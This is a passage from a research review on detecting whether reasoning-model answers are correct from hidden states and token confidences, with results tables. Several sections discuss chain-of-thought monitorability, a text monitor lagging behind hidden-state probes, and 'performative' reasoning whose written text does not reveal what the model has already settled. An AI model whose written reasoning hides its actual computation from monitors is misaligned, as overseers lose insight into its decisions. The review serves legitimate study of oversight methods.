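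$$d(A, B) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert a_\ell - b_\ell \rVert.$$

CLUE labels a new trace correct if its delta $\Delta$ is closer to the success centroid $V_{\text{succ}}$ than to the failure centroid $V_{\text{fail}}$, that is, if $d(\Delta, V_{\text{succ}}) < d(\Delta, V_{\text{fail}})$. For example, with one layer, a success centroid at (2, 0) and a failure centroid at (0, 2), a delta of (1.5, 1) is 1.12 from the success centroid and 1.80 from the failure centroid, so CLUE labels the trace correct.

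Liang and colleagues call the method training-free because it involves no gradient descent. But the centroids come from 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect traces, all labelled, on earlier AIME problems and on MATH. With a single layer, the rule is also exactly a linear probe, since a delta is closer to the success centroid whenever

$$\Delta \cdot (V_{\text{succ}} - V_{\text{fail}}) > \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\lVert V_{\text{succ}} \rVert^2 - \lVert V_{\text{fail}} \rVert^2\bigr).$$

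This is the same difference of averages that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used on the question's last token. Averaging distances over many layers makes the full rule slightly nonlinear, but CLUE is best understood as a simple supervised probe.

The first test compared CLUE with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which judged either the final reply or the full trace, so the baseline did not use token confidence. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 64 solutions per problem. The "commoner label" column shows the accuracy of giving every solution the same label, whichever label is correct more often.

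| Solutions by | Test | Commoner label | CLUE | GPT-4o, reply | GPT-4o, full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 80.9 | 58.6 | 47.5 |
| Nemotron 1.5B | AIME 2025 | 65.0 | 85.2 | 59.2 | 47.1 |
| Polaris 4B | AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 81.1 | 80.1 | 64.3 |
| Polaris 4B | AIME 2025 | 75.4 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 59.3 |

For Nemotron, CLUE is at least 20 points more accurate than always guessing the more common label, but for Polaris it is only about 2 points more accurate. On Polaris's AIME 2024 solutions, CLUE recognised 89.5% of the correct ones and 51.3% of the incorrect ones, while GPT-4o, judging the reply, recognised 84.3% and 63.1%. GPT-4o therefore caught more of the mistakes, although its overall accuracy was slightly lower.

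Liang and colleagues then ranked the 64 solutions to each problem by distance to the success centroid and took a majority vote among the closest 16. They compared this with a vote over all 64 and with DeepConf, which selects solutions by token confidence.

| Model | Test | Vote over 64 | DeepConf | CLUE, vote over closest 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 70.0 |
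| Nemotron 1.5B | AIME 2025 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 43.3 |
| Nemotron 1.5B | GPQA | 44.4 | 40.2 | 44.4 |
| Polaris 4B | AIME 2024 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Polaris 4B | AIME 2025 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 83.3 |
| Polaris 4B | GPQA | 56.6 | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek 8B | AIME 2024 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek 8B | AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek 8B | GPQA | 61.1 | 62.1 | 62.6 |

CLUE does at least as well as DeepConf in every row, even on GPQA, where its centroids were built only from mathematics. Its largest gain is four more problems out of 30, on AIME 2024 with Nemotron. With DeepSeek 8B, the strongest model on AIME, the two methods tie on both contests and CLUE leads by half a point on GPQA. Unlike DeepConf, CLUE learns from labelled traces, which may explain some of its lead on the weaker models.

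The ranking also depends less on movement than you would expect from the definition. All 64 attempts at a problem have the same starting state because they share a prompt. Subtracting that state shifts every attempt by the same amount, so the attempts differ only in their end states.

CLUE did poorly on two models that had learned to reason by imitating worked solutions. Ranking their traces by their own hidden states barely matched a majority vote. When Nemotron read the traces of one of them, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 80.0%. Liang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which Nemotron went through, separates right from wrong more cleanly because it also trains on failures. The models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled test. But it shows that the signal can come from a model that didn't write the trace, as Liu and colleagues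 found when Gemma read Llama's trivia answers. The later conference version, *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2026), restricts the method to tasks with a reliable check on success, such as a reference answer.

### Movement by layer and token

Averages over 500-token blocks hide where the movement happens. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) mapped it for every token and layer, using the change from one token to the next and the change from one layer to the next:

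$$\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,\ell] = \lVert h_t^{(\ell)} - h_{t-1}^{(\ell)} \rVert, \qquad \Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,\ell] = \lVert h_t^{(\ell)} - h_t^{(\ell-1)} \rVert.$$

In Qwen3 0.6B, a small reasoning model, both changes were larger in correct traces than in incorrect ones, mainly near the end. The difference in $\Delta_{\text{time}}$ appeared in many of the higher layers, while the difference in $\Delta_{\text{layer}}$ appeared in only a few. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, showed little difference in either. In Qwen3, the gap was widest in subjects such as mathematics and physics, and much narrower in history and law.

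Their summary score, StALT, averages the change between tokens, giving more weight to layers that transform the current token most:

$$\text{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W[t,\ell]\,\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,\ell], \qquad W[t,\ell] = \frac{e^{\Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,\ell]/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,k]/\tau}}.$$

Furuya and Tanimura set $\tau = 1$. For each of the three larger Qwen3 models they tested, the AUROC on MATH is the same to four decimal places at $\tau = 1$ as in the limit $\tau \to 0$, where a single layer gets all the weight. So in practice, StALT seems to measure how much the state changes from token to token at whichever layer is most active.

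A high StALT predicts a correct answer, whereas a high Cumulative Change predicts an incorrect one. These results are compatible because only StALT divides by the number of tokens, so a short trace with large steps has a high StALT and a low Cumulative Change.

Furuya and Tanimura also report the length baseline that "Tracing the Traces" lacks. The table gives AUROC for two reasoning models, with token count and entropy negated so that short traces and confident traces score high. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam.

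| Dataset | Qwen3 8B: token count | Entropy | StALT | gpt-oss-20b: token count | Entropy | StALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| GPQA | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| MMLU-Pro, science | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| MMLU-Pro, other | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

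Token count separates correct from incorrect traces about as well as StALT for Qwen3 and clearly better for gpt-oss-20b. The two are also close on MATH for the smaller Qwen3 models, where token count scores 0.78 (1.7B) and 0.71 (4B) and StALT scores 0.78 and 0.69. Averaged over all five reasoning models and five datasets, token count reaches 0.72 and StALT 0.69. StALT still separates correct from incorrect traces of similar length in Qwen3 4B, so it isn't just a measure of length. But the token-count scores are close to the 0.71 to 0.74 that Vilas and colleagues report for their measures, which makes the lack of a length baseline in their study more serious.

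On GSM8K, the direction of the hidden state seems to carry as much of the signal as the distance it moves. A version of StALT based on the cosine similarity between neighbouring tokens had AUROCs of 0.19, 0.17 and 0.16 for the three Qwen3 models, and reversing the sign turns these into 0.81, 0.83 and 0.84, about the same as StALT. Furuya and Tanimura conclude instead that the signal lies more in the size of the movement than in its direction, because StALT did much better than the cosine version with its original sign.

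Movement is also a poor measure of a model's capability. When Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on worked solutions to a set of mathematics problems, its accuracy on those problems rose slightly while its StALT fell steadily.

### Learning from the sequence of confidences

If movement scores can use the whole trace, so can output scores. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* tests this with NeuralConf, a small neural network that receives only a sequence of token confidences. It sees neither the text nor the hidden states. Its confidence measure comes from DeepConf, which averages the negative log-probabilities of the $k = 20$ most likely tokens at each position:

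$$c_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j).$$

High values mean high confidence because when one token takes nearly all the probability, the others have small probabilities and so large negative logs. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31.

DeepConf reduces these values to a fixed summary, such as their average over the last 2,048 tokens or the level of the least confident stretches of the trace, and keeps only the more confident traces for the vote. NeuralConf instead learns from labelled traces which patterns in the sequence go with correct answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote the training traces, 128 for each of 600 questions per dataset. On new questions from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, NeuralConf had a higher AUROC than the plain average at every length tested, from the last 4 tokens to the last 2,048. The order of the confidences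 therefore contains information that averaging discards.

This made less difference to the final answers. Weighting each trace's vote by its NeuralConf score raised accuracy from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU. Each dataset had 300 test questions, so each gain was about two questions or fewer. Keeping only the most confident 10% of traces did worse than a simple vote, perhaps because it left only about 13 of the 128. On ReClor, a set of logical reading questions with tempting wrong options, NeuralConf was only modestly above chance for the 1.5B model, though it did much better for a 7B model.

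### Answer preferences at each step

Another way to use the whole trace is to check repeatedly which answer the model favours. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) do this for multiple-choice questions in *STEP*. They cut a finished trace after each of its $T$ steps, add "Final Answer:" and read the logits of the answer options, without generating more text. A softmax over these logits alone gives $q_i(a_j)$, the model's preference for option $a_j$ after step $i$.

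The score is a weighted average of the preference for the answer $\hat a$ that the model eventually gave, with later steps counting more:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i\, q_i(\hat a)}{\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{\beta i/T}.$$

Suppose the preferences over three steps are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.95 in one trace, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.95 in another. Both traces end with the same confidence, but with $\beta = 3$ the first scores 0.81 and the second 0.69.

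Yu and colleagues compared this score with token confidence averaged over the generated text and with three untrained measures of hidden-state movement. The table gives AUROC on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each column includes only the best of the three movement measures.

| Model and score | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Belebele | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, entropy | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
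| Qwen2.5 7B, best movement measure | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, stepwise preference | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B, entropy | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B, best movement measure | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B, stepwise preference | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

None of these scores uses labels, and in this comparison the output-based scores did much better than the movement measures. But the movement measures differed from those in "Tracing the Traces", and the traces were short, usually with fewer than ten steps. The method also needs a known list of options, so in this form it can't score open-ended answers.

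One reading at the end of the trace would probably do nearly as well as following the whole trace. For Llama, performance levelled off at $\beta$ between 5 and 10, and with five steps and $\beta = 10$, the last step already has 86% of the weight. Vilas and colleagues also read the output after the trace, with the same two words as a prompt, and found little signal of correctness. However, they used the distribution over the whole vocabulary, where uncertainty about formatting can mix with uncertainty about the answer. Their models also reasoned for thousands of tokens and may have been nearly certain by the end, whether they were right or wrong.

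### Equal labels and equal access to the trace

Labels matter at least as much as the choice of tokens. In *Beyond Scalars*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) summarise a trace by its displacement, which is nearly the same as Net Change, and its average curvature, which measures how sharply the path turns. They use labelled traces to find the eight directions in which the movement of correct and incorrect traces differs most, and to fit a simple classifier to these two measures. For a DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, the classifier's AUROC averages 0.79 over six datasets, compared with 0.58 for entropy and 0.76 for an ordinary linear probe, which is also trained with labels. On each of the four models tested, measuring movement improves on the probe by only about 0.03.

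The measures in "Beyond Scalars" are also nearly output measures. Jiang and colleagues take the last layer's state $h$ and define the distance between two states as $\lVert W h_a - W h_b \rVert$, where $W$ is the output matrix. If the saved state is the one the model multiplies by $W$ to get its logits, this is the distance between the two states' logits, and anyone with the full logits could compute the same displacement and curvature. In that case, the measures' advantage over entropy doesn't show that the logits lack the signal.

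None of these studies trains a hidden-state classifier and an output classifier on the same labels and the same full trace. NeuralConf uses the labels and a long stretch of the trace, but it was not compared with a probe. The closest result is Chiu and Liu's for diffusion models, where a probe beat a classifier trained on output confidence. That classifier received only averages, and NeuralConf's success suggests that the full sequence would have narrowed the gap. Hidden states may well keep some advantage, particularly in small models such as Nemotron, but it is probably much smaller than the difference between 0.74 and 0.49.

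## Whether the written reasoning lags behind the hidden states

All of those scores try to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have also used hidden states to predict which answer a model will eventually give, whether or not it is correct. If the correct option is C but the model is going to answer B, a probe that outputs "B" after the first sentence of the reasoning has predicted the final answer, but its output doesn't indicate that the answer is wrong. This kind of probe can show that the answer is readable from the hidden states long before the model writes it.

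### Reading the same partial trace in three ways

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this lag in two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used four-option questions from GPQA Diamond and from MMLU-Redux, a re-checked version of MMLU. They cut each reasoning trace at many points and tried to predict the model's final choice from the part before the cut.

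Their *attention probe* takes one layer's hidden states for all the tokens so far. In its simplest form, such a probe learns a vector $q$, which sets how much each token counts, and a matrix $V$ with one row per option:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_i}}{\sum_{j\le t} e^{q\cdot h_j}}, \qquad \hat p = \mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(V\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_i h_i\Bigr),$$

where $t$ is the last token before the cut. Boppana and colleagues trained the probes on MMLU traces and applied them to GPQA unchanged.

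*Forced answering* uses the model's outputs instead. As in Yu and colleagues' stepwise score, the experimenter ends the reasoning at the cut, adds the start of a reply and reads the model's preference from the logits of the answer options.

The third predictor was a text monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It read the question and the partial trace and named the option the model seemed likely to choose, or "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. It was instructed not to solve the question itself.

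### Single tokens and pooled tokens

For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, the best attention probe predicted the final answer with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over positions in the trace. A linear probe on a single token reached 31.9%, where chance is about 28%. Boppana and colleagues attribute the gap to the answer being present only at particular tokens, which a probe needs to find. This fits earlier results. Zhang and colleagues' successful single-token probes read the last token of a chunk that contained an answer, and Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the exact answer tokens.

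In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference when predicting whether a model's reply would be harmful. Across seven reasoning models, probes on the last token had an average AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.925 for probes that took the maximum over all tokens. The last-token probe's output changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so a single reading was unreliable.

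The linear probe's 31.9% may still be too low, because Boppana and colleagues tuned the training settings for the attention probe and reused them for the linear one. These settings can matter a lot: the attention probe did no better than chance at the lowest learning rate they tried. Their control, an attention probe trained on random labels, scored 28.2%, but it is uninformative because the test questions were new.

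### Easy and hard questions

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor could identify the answer only later. On GPQA, all three started low and improved gradually. To measure the difference between the probe and the monitor, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy along the trace and averaged the gap between the slopes, $|\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}|$. A value of zero means each stretch of text helps both methods equally. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.85 to 0.95 over the trace and the monitor's rises steadily from 0.25 to 0.95. The slopes then differ by 0.60.

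| Model and dataset | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing it. By their measure, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is often performative on MMLU but hardly ever on GPQA. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS, whose GPQA figure is about half its MMLU figure. Because the measure compares the slopes of the probe and the monitor, it can miss a delay. If the probe stays 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the slope difference is zero.

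Part of the probes' lead over the monitor on MMLU comes from the monitor's instructions, which did not allow it to solve the question. A capable model could often guess the final answer to an easy question by solving it. The probes had no such restriction, and the successful ones beat chance before the reasoning began. A second monitor that was allowed to solve the question would show how much of the probes' lead depends on the hidden states of the model under study.

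Model size has an effect similar to that of difficulty. In smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, the probe's average accuracy on MMLU rose from 55.4% with 1.5 billion parameters to 73.4% with 32 billion. For the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. The same question is harder for a small model, which seems to need the written steps more. The figures for the 14B and 32B models are less certain because the probes failed at many layers, possibly because their training was unstable.

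### Asking the model for its answer

The written reasoning can lag behind the hidden states even when the model's outputs do not. When the probe and forced answering disagreed early in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, forced answering matched the model's final choice more often. Forced answering also did better on GPQA for both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, though the probe had not been trained on that dataset. The probe did better only for GPT-OSS on MMLU. For these large models, much of what the text leaves out is therefore available from the logits when the model is forced to answer.

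Forced answering adds several tokens after the cut, and at each one the model can draw on the hidden states of all the preceding text. The resulting logits differ from those the model computes at the cut while it is reasoning, which give probabilities for the next word of the trace, perhaps "However" or "Let's". A correct prediction therefore doesn't show that the ordinary output probabilities contained the answer. It also doesn't show whether the model had already reached the answer or worked it out when asked.

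The probe was clearly more accurate than forced answering in the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In the models with 14 and 32 billion, forced answering matched the probe in the first half of the trace and then declined. Forced answering probably did worse partly because cutting a trace short produces text unlike anything the model would write by itself. The hidden states were the better source of information about correctness here, at least compared with this one way of getting an answer from the model.

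Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced three other reasoning models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. They excluded traces on questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Confidence usually jumped in a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Google's Gemma 4 26B, but after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, so the model family affected the timing more than the difficulty of the task did.

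Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text after the jump still mattered by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, the final answer stayed the same in 95% of cases, and when they changed half, it stayed the same in 72%. When they changed 20% or half of the numbers before the jump and removed the later text, the answer stayed the same in 61% and 27% of cases, respectively. They conclude that the later steps have little or no influence. "Little" seems right, but "no" is too strong, because changing half the numbers after the jump altered more than a quarter of the answers.

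The written reasoning can also reach the answer before a measurement of the hidden states detects it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a model that had to find a minimum value and derived an inequality ending in 16, the answer. The logit lens, which applies the output matrix to hidden states from earlier layers, gave the answer a probability of 0.00 at that step and 1.00 at the next, where the model wrote that the minimum was 16. The logit lens had probably detected that the model was about to write the answer, rather than that it had worked it out.

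### Backtracking and early stopping

If a model is confident from the start, phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" might not reflect real doubt. Boppana and colleagues found that the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU. The monitor marked 2.0% of the steps in these traces as backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisation, compared with 4.5% in the other traces. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

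These moments are therefore linked to real uncertainty, but less closely than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, they occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction. Their timing is also inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a large shift on MMLU, but not on GPQA, and the pattern changed with the window size and the threshold for a shift.

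The probe can also end the reasoning early. Boppana and colleagues report that this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA at similar accuracy. In two settings they describe in detail, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its original accuracy while using 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and 50% fewer on GPQA. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' correctness probe, this rule will also stop at a wrong answer if the model is sure to give it. It takes less computation than forced answering because it uses vectors that the model has already computed.

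### Moving hidden states into another run

Probes can show only that hidden states correlate with an answer. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested whether the states can make the model produce one. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They then replaced the hidden state at the last token of the answer-only prompt with the state of one token from the reasoning, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

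Llama was right on 8.7% of questions when answering directly and on 84.6% when reasoning. For 99.5% of questions, at least one patch led to the correct answer, including most of those where the reasoning had failed. But the researchers could try a separate patch for every token and tested layer, often thousands per question. When they replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the patches still worked.

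Most successful patches seem to start the model reasoning rather than supply a finished answer. Patches succeeded 62.5% of the time when the model wrote out full reasoning afterward, but only 10.8% when it gave just an answer, hardly more than the 8.7% success rate without any patch. States from the first quarter of the trace also worked better than those from the last quarter (33.6% versus 22.0%), although a result worked out along the way should be easiest to find near the end.

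A follow-up from November 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks. On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's led to the correct answer. With no patch, the direct prompt was right 46% of the time for Llama and 52% for Qwen, so a typical patch lowers accuracy. Some of the successes must also be on questions that the model would have answered correctly anyway. The clearest exceptions are in arithmetic. On multistep sums, Llama's direct answers were right 0.4% of the time, while 11% of its states led to the correct answer.

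Linear probes could predict which states would succeed, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. The controls described earlier showed that position in the trace doesn't explain this. The probes were weaker on Qwen's yes-or-no tasks, where 46% of patches succeeded, close to the rate for guessing. The AUROC was only 0.52 on one of these tasks, a test of causal judgement. If many of those successes were luck, no probe could predict them. The study didn't compare the probes with a baseline from the output probabilities, so a score based on logits might have identified the same states.

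The researchers also used the successful and failed states to build a direction for each question. Turning the direct prompt's last state towards it raised accuracy to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, with about 19 generated tokens per question. However, building the direction requires knowing the correct answer, and an average of states that make the model output "B" may simply be another such state. This explanation is less convincing for multistep sums, where Llama wrote 55 tokens of working on average. A single direction averaged over all of a task's questions did not improve accuracy, even on those same questions.

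### Whether reasoning is mainly latent

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should by default treat reasoning as a path through hidden states that the text only partly reflects. The paper compares this view with two alternatives: that reasoning happens in the written text itself, and that the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation in any form. The second would explain why meaningless filler tokens preserve much of that benefit on some tasks.

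Wang's case rests partly on evidence that hidden states predict answers, or their correctness, before the text reveals them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because forced answering often predicts the answer as well as a probe does, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare their correctness probes with a text or logit baseline. Interventions are better evidence. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, pushing hidden states along a direction for the decision to call a tool reversed that decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the task. The text that followed often gave reasons for the new decision rather than against it.

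The best argument against such a lag comes from the architecture. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that in a transformer, any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the written text. A result computed in layer 10 can feed only into layer 11 and above, at the same token or at later ones. After the last layer, the model can continue from that result only by writing a token, which it then processes starting at the first layer. A model with 32 layers can therefore take only a limited number of dependent steps without writing a token.

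On this account, the hidden states can indicate the answer before the text does on questions that need few steps, while on hard questions the two should progress together. DeepSeek-R1 shows this pattern on MMLU and GPQA. Calling the reasoning "mainly latent" therefore seems fair for easy questions but not for hard ones, although progressing together doesn't prove that the written reasoning produces the answer.

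Wang accepts that the text can matter more than the hidden states when a task forces explicit intermediate steps. Wang also specifies what would count against the paper's view, such as repeated experiments in which changes to the text affect answers more than matched changes to the hidden states, with computation held fixed. Scalena and colleagues ran half of such an experiment, because they altered numbers in the text but made no matching change to the hidden states.

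More questions also become easy as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, found that models reason better without a written trace when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some architecture changes have the same effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. The written reasoning may therefore come to lag behind the hidden states on harder questions than it does now. Forced answering should improve as well, because it depends on the same ability to answer without writing out the steps.

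## Tests against difficulty, length and the visible text

A probe can predict whether an answer will be correct without detecting anything about the particular solution. Models are wrong more often on hard questions and in long traces, and a probe could use either pattern because hidden states reflect the question and the position in the trace. The trace may also already state an answer, which leaves the probe only to classify that answer as right or wrong. It may also contain phrases that would warn any reader, such as Mistral's statements that none of the options fits.

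Researchers can rule out difficulty as an explanation by comparing answers to the same question, or reduce its influence by adding facts about the question to the baseline. They can control for length by probing every trace after the same number of tokens, and can keep the probe from using a stated answer by cutting the trace before any answer appears. To test whether telling phrases explain the probe's accuracy, they can train a text classifier on exactly the tokens the probe covers.

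### Recognising hard questions

Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each, and a score depends only on the question.

| Question | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Score of every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |

Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, and answers a hard question ten times and gets one right. Every answer to the easy question has a score of 0.9, and every answer to the hard question has a score of 0.1. The score is perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are correct and 10% of those scored 0.1 are. There are 100 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The score ranks 81 of them correctly, because the correct answer belongs to the easy question and the wrong one to the hard question. It ties on the 18 pairs in which both answers belong to the same question,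 and it ranks the last pair wrongly. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.90. Within either question, the AUROC is only 0.5, because all the answers have the same score.

Probes distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question better than chance, but much less well than their overall scores suggest. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear probe on the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer. It tested the probe on four factual datasets, with ten traces for each of 1,000 questions per dataset. For Qwen3 14B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.948 over all answers and 0.743 among answers to the same question. Pooled over the four datasets, the within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral 3 8B.

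Xi and colleagues compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with how often the same answer appeared among the ten samples, but not with a logit baseline. Within questions, stated confidence scored 0.596 for Qwen and 0.544 for Ministral, and answer frequency scored 0.637 and 0.669. The probe therefore contains some information about the particular answer, but no more than a count of repeated answers does. Unlike the count, the probe needs only one trace.

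Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well the question alone predicts whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. They embedded each question with a separate model of only 22.7 million parameters, which can hold few facts, and trained a classifier on the embeddings. The AUROC was 0.83 on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and between 0.66 and 0.71 on five other datasets. The classifier works partly because Llama answers questions on some subjects better than on others. Incomplete answer keys also contribute. If the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, for example, other correct answers count as wrong, and this happens more in some subjects than in others.

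They then split ParaRel so that the test questions came from subjects not in the training data. Token confidence here means the average of the highest probabilities at the first answer token.

| Score for Llama 3 8B | AUROC, same subjects | AUROC, new subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only classifier | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Token confidence | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Token confidence, one-word answers | 0.69 | 0.73 |

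The probe's lead over the question-only classifier grows on new subjects, so the probe detects more than the subject of a question. However, token confidence performs slightly better than the probe when the model is told to answer in one word. Seo and colleagues subtract the question-only AUROC from the probe's to estimate how much of the score is specific to the model. The difference is only a rough guide, because AUROCs aren't additive and a larger question-only classifier might have scored higher.

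Two 2026 studies found that hidden states add little or nothing to a good measure of difficulty. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sorted questions into three categories, which the models answered correctly 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5% of the time, and used the category as one of its baselines for predicting correctness. A hidden-state probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline, less than the variation between test folds. Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusion of a logical argument. Four features of the question, including the number of premises and the prompt length, predicted success on new kinds of problem better than any of their probes did before the answer began.

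### Subtracting length and format

Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from each entry of the hidden state. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, applied the same kind of correction to the probe's output. Their probes had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier on features of the text. Removing the linear effects of trace length, difficulty, problem source and answer form lowered the probes' AUROC to 0.73 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.72 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

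This correction can remove too much. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3 14B to classify questions as deductive, inductive or abductive, not to predict correctness. The probes' accuracy fell from 100% to chance after they removed the linear effects of the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length. They conclude that the probes had detected only format.

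But all the deductive questions came from one dataset, all the inductive ones from another and all the abductive ones from a third. The dataset and the label were the same variable, so removing one had to remove the other, whatever the hidden states contained. The experiment shows that the original 100% is not evidence of separate reasoning types, but it can't show that format is the whole explanation. That would require testing each type of reasoning in several formats. A correctness study would have the same problem if nearly all its correct answers came from one dataset and nearly all its wrong ones from another.

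### Cutting before the answer

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, whose fourth version appeared in November 2026, applies most of these controls to one signal. Its only author, Jan Kirin, studied Ouro-RLTT, a small model with 2.6 billion parameters. The model is *looped*, meaning that it applies the same 48 layers four times to each token before predicting the next one. Most of the tests use artificial logic questions, which give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

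Earlier versions of the study cut each answer at the line beginning "FINAL ANSWER:" and trained a probe on everything before it. On 680 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.652 for a baseline of text length, token log-probabilities and whether the answer had reached the token limit. But when Kirin checked 1,557 of the answers, 56% had already stated the correct conclusion before that line. In a typical case, the model concluded that the statement was true and then wrote the corresponding letter on the final line. The probe may therefore have detected whether a stated answer was correct, instead of predicting whether the model would answer correctly. Other cuts came too early, because the model sometimes wrote an empty answer line before it started to reason.

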